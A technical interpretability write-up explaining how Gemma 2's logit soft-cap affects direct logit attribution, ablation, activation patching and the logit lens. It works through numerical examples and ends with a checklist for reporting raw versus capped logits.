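### Choose an attribution for the question

Suppose three components make up the raw logits of 42 and 36: an attention head that contributes 8 and 1, an MLP that contributes 10 to both, and everything else, which contributes 24 and 25. The table shows how much of the first token's lead each method assigns to each component:

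| Component | Raw difference | Local slopes | Secant slopes from zero | Secant slope between the tokens | Fall in the capped difference on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 7 | 1.42 | 4.36 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| MLP | 0 | -0.89 | -0.62 | 0 | -1.10 |
| Everything else | -1 | -2.44 | -2.19 | -0.26 | -4.03 |
| Sum | 6 | -1.90 | 1.55 | 1.55 | -3.25 |

**Raw logits** are the right choice for describing how much each component contributes to a token's logit. The contributions are exact, given the frozen divisor, and don't depend on how the other components change the cap's slope. They don't measure effects on probability.

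**Local slopes.** Multiplying each contribution by its token's cap slope is accurate only for small changes, as with attention scores. If the head's output grew by 1 percent, the capped difference would rise by about 0.014, as the local slopes predict. For the whole head, the slopes give a contribution of 1.42, but removing the head lowers the difference by 1.88. The slope-weighted contributions sum to -1.90, which is the rate at which the capped difference would change if every component grew in the same proportion, so the sum need not match the observed difference of 1.55.

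**Secant slopes** give contributions that sum to an observed change, but the result depends on the two points chosen. The third numerical column uses the slope between zero and each token's logit, which is 26.56/42 = 0.63 for one token and 25.01/36 = 0.69 for the other. The fourth uses the slope between the two tokens' logits, 1.55/6 = 0.26. Both columns sum to 1.55, but the head's contribution is 4.36 in the third and 1.81 in the fourth. The between-token slope keeps the order of the raw attributions and assigns zero to contributions the tokens share, so it is suitable for explaining why one token has a higher logit than another in a single run.

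For two runs of a model, such as a prompt and an altered version of it, the natural points for the secant are a token's raw logits in those runs. Multiplying each component's change in raw contribution by the secant slope gives that component's share of the change in the capped logit, and the shares sum exactly to that change. When the token's raw logit is the same in both runs, the secant slope is undefined and the local slope replaces it. The raw contributions can still differ between the runs in this case, as long as their changes cancel.

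**Removing a component and recomputing the output** measures the component's effect, including its effect on probability. Without the MLP, the raw logits would be 32 and 26, with a capped difference of 2.66, so the MLP lowers the first token's lead by 1.10 although its raw attribution is zero. As with attention scores, these effects don't sum to the capped total.

The figures in the last column keep the final norm's divisor fixed to isolate the effect of the cap. To calculate the complete direct effect, the analyst subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream, recomputes the norm, multiplies by the unembedding matrix, applies the cap and takes the softmax. This doesn't require rerunning the layers. To include the responses of later layers, the analyst has to remove the component's output during a forward pass.

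Recomputing the norm can also have a different effect than in an uncapped model. If a removal shrinks the residual stream, the norm scales up the remaining logits. This widens every logit difference in an uncapped model, but with a cap of 30, it narrows the difference between any two tokens whose raw logits are both above about 23. For example, scaling raw logits of 42 and 36 up by 10 percent raises their difference from 6 to 6.6 but lowers the capped difference from 1.55 to 1.36. The errors that researchers measured in GPT-2 from freezing the divisor may therefore differ in sign as well as size in Gemma 2.

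### What needs no correction

Because the cap preserves order, several common results are the same for raw and capped logits:

- The top token and the order of all tokens are unchanged, and so is any accuracy score that depends only on them.
- The sign of a difference between two tokens' logits is unchanged.
- Within one run, the order of components by their contribution to a single token's logit is also the order of their removal effects on that capped logit, as long as the divisor is fixed.

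Rounding can give two tokens with clearly different raw logits the same capped logit. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and near a raw logit of 42 that step in the capped logit corresponds to a raw difference of about 0.6.

Probabilities, losses, the sizes of logit differences and comparisons between prompts all depend on the capped logits. Capping shrinks a raw difference of 6 to 1.55 when the raw logits are 42 and 36, but only to 5.48 when they are 12 and 6. If a head contributes 2 to the raw difference on a prompt of each kind, averaging raw attributions over a dataset treats the two contributions as equal and can completely hide that the head has far less influence on the odds in the first prompt.

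The same problem affects comparisons with uncapped models such as Gemma 3. In an uncapped model, a raw logit difference of 6 always means a probability ratio of 403. In Gemma 2, the same difference can mean a ratio almost that large or one close to 1, depending on how large the raw logits are. Changes in log probability are a better measure for comparing the models.

### The logit lens

The logit lens decodes the residual stream at an intermediate layer by applying the final norm and the unembedding matrix to it, as if the model ended there. This shows which tokens already have the highest logits.

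The recipe in TransformerLens stops at the unembedding, so for Gemma 2 it gives uncapped logits. Its example tracks the rank of " road" in a very small model's predictions after "Why did the chicken cross the". The token's zero-based rank improves from 4,442 at the embedding to 6 after the last layer. Capping the logits would not change a plot of ranks like this one.

Computing lens probabilities requires applying the cap. In the first example, a lens without the cap would give the top token 99.8 percent at the last layer, while the model gives it 82.5 percent. The last layer is a useful place to test the lens, because a lens that includes the cap should reproduce the model's own output there.

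At earlier layers, whether to include the cap in the logit lens depends on the question. Suppose the raw logits of two tokens are 12 and 6 halfway through the model and 42 and 36 at the end. The first token's raw lead stays at 6, but its capped lead falls from 5.48 to 1.55, which cuts the probability ratio from about 240 to 4.7. The capped lens is the right one for finding what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. But the fall in the capped lead doesn't show that the later layers promoted the second token over the first. They may have raised both raw logits equally, in which case the cap alone narrowed the gap.

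The final norm makes the raw lens easier to interpret across layers. It normalizes each intermediate stream separately, so the vector has the same length at every layer before the gain is applied. If a token's raw lens logit grows with depth, the stream is therefore pointing more strongly toward that token, rather than just getting larger.

### How far Gemma 2's logits go into the cap

The examples at 42 reflect a measurement from *Whose Effect Is It?* by Tanyel and Ayvaz. They studied activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into its run on another, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts about things such as cities, and sentences where the model has to supply a name. Gemma 2 9B was the only model with capped logits.

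Each test pair has two prompts with different correct answers. The outcome measured is the change in the log odds between those answers, computed from the capped logits for Gemma. For the measurements relevant here, the researchers patched the residual stream after the last layer at the last position. Copying the whole vector reproduces the second prompt's output exactly, because only the final norm, the unembedding and the cap remain. Copying the change along only one direction can have a smaller or larger effect than copying the whole vector.

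They then computed the raw logits of the two answers at the midpoint between the two prompts' final states. Over 57 Gemma tasks, the median absolute value was 42, or 1.4 times the cap. The cap's slope at that value is 0.22, so only about a fifth of a small change in a raw logit reaches the softmax. The measurement covers answer tokens on chosen tasks and doesn't show how large the logits of other tokens are. But it suggests that the cap matters a great deal for the tokens that direct logit attribution usually examines.

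The cap also made linear predictions worse. Tanyel and Ayvaz predicted the largest effect that patching a single direction could have, using only an angle. It is the angle θ between the direction in which the answer's log odds increase fastest and the average change in the state from one prompt to the other. If all pairs share the first direction, the predicted maximum is

(1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

times the effect of patching the whole state. At the uncapped models' median angle of 79.7 degrees, that is 3.3 times. On tasks where every pair had the same two answers, the median error of the prediction was between 2.1 and 5.6 percent in each of the uncapped models, and 28 percent in Gemma 2.

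To find out how much of this came from the cap, they removed it and kept the weights, prompts and hidden states the same:

| Measure | With the cap | Cap removed | Other large model families | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the linear estimate for patching the whole state | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.025 to 0.039 | 100 percent |
| Share of tasks where a trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100 percent |
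| Error of the angle in predicting the linear maximum, relative to the whole-state estimate (absolute log) | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.046 to 0.050 | 74.5 percent |
| How closely the gradients share one direction (1 is perfect) | 0.98049 | 0.99988 | 0.99995 to 0.99996 | 99.6 percent |
| Excess of the exact effect over the linear estimate, for patching along the shared direction | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.027 to 0.038 | 100 percent |

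The values are medians over tasks, except in the second row. Removing the cap brought three measures into the range of the other families and closed most of the gap on the remaining two. The table does not give a corrected value for the 28 percent error, but a separate comparison suggests that the cap caused most of it. The largest exact effect was clearly above the linear maximum in 47 of 71 tasks with the cap, with a median ratio of 1.26, and in none without it.

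### How the final norm and the cap combine

Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest, in an explanation they call exploratory, that the norm makes the raw logits follow a curve as the final state moves in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (4, -3) both have length 5, so dividing each by its length gives a first coordinate of 0.8. The vector halfway between them, (4, 0), has length 4, so its first coordinate becomes 1. The first coordinate is larger at the halfway point because the vector there is shorter and is divided by a smaller number.

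In Gemma 2, the answers' raw logits at the halfway state were further from zero than the average of their values at the two ends of the path, by a median of 0.042 times the cap, or about 1.3. For a raw logit near 42, this difference lowers the slope of the cap from 0.22 to 0.20. The linear estimate uses the gradient at the halfway state, so its slope is too low for the path as a whole and it underestimates the effect.

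The shape of the cap also contributes to the error in the same direction. Above about 0.66 times the cap, or a raw logit of 20, the slope falls more and more slowly as the logit rises, so its average over an interval is higher than its value at the midpoint. This accounts for little of the error. For a logit at the median level that moved by the median amount, about 10, using the midpoint slope caused an error of only 1.2 percent.

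To separate the effects of the norm and the cap, the researchers calculated how far the cap raised the exact effect of patching the whole state above the linear estimate. The median was about 15 percent, but it would have been 3 percent if the raw logits had changed linearly. Most of the error therefore comes from the norm's curvature and the cap acting together.

This explains only part of the failure to predict the largest effect. The cap raised the ratio of that effect to its linear prediction by about 30 percent, roughly twice as much as it raised the ratio for the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not work out what caused the rest of the failure. The results also come from one capped model, which they decided to analyse separately after seeing its results. Still, the effect of removing the cap is strong evidence that the cap causes most of the difference, whatever the exact mechanism.

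The shift was larger for tasks whose answer logits were further into the cap's saturating range, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though this analysis was also exploratory. An analyst can therefore use the raw logits of the relevant tokens as a warning sign before relying on gradients.

The 28 percent is the error of a linear prediction of the largest effect that patching a state had on the capped log odds. Direct logit attribution splits the raw logit of a single run without linearly approximating the cap, so its contributions to that logit have no such error. This finding matters when an analyst uses local slopes to convert raw contributions into predicted changes in log odds. Those slopes usually come from the observed run, at one end of the change, where they can be less accurate than the halfway slopes that Tanyel and Ayvaz used.

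### A reporting checklist for logits

1. Give the cap's value and say whether each number refers to raw or capped logits. Confirm that the loaded model applies the cap.

2. Say whether the unembedding matrix is centred. In a capped model, check that weight processing left the log probabilities unchanged, including those of tokens other than the top one.

3. Show that the raw contributions sum to the raw logit and that applying the cap to the sum gives the model's returned logit. Use 32-bit precision for this check.

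4. Give the raw logits of the tokens under study and their cap slopes. With a cap of 30, the slope falls below 0.9 at a raw logit of 9.8 in either direction, below 0.8 at 14.4, below 0.5 at 26.4 and below 0.1 at 54.6.

5. List each component's average contribution over the vocabulary separately from its contributions to individual tokens.

6. Give the raw and the capped difference for each pair of tokens. For the first example, the entry would be 6 raw and 1.55 capped.

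7. Name the method behind any contribution in capped units. For a secant slope, state both points. For a local slope, limit the claim to small changes, or show the result of a removal beside it.

8. Support claims about probability by removing the component and recomputing the final norm, the cap and the softmax over the whole vocabulary. Say whether the later layers ran again.

9. Compare prompts or models by changes in log probability. If raw attributions appear as well, give the level of the logits in each case.

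10. For the logit lens, say whether the cap was applied, and check that the last layer matches the model's output if the results include probabilities.
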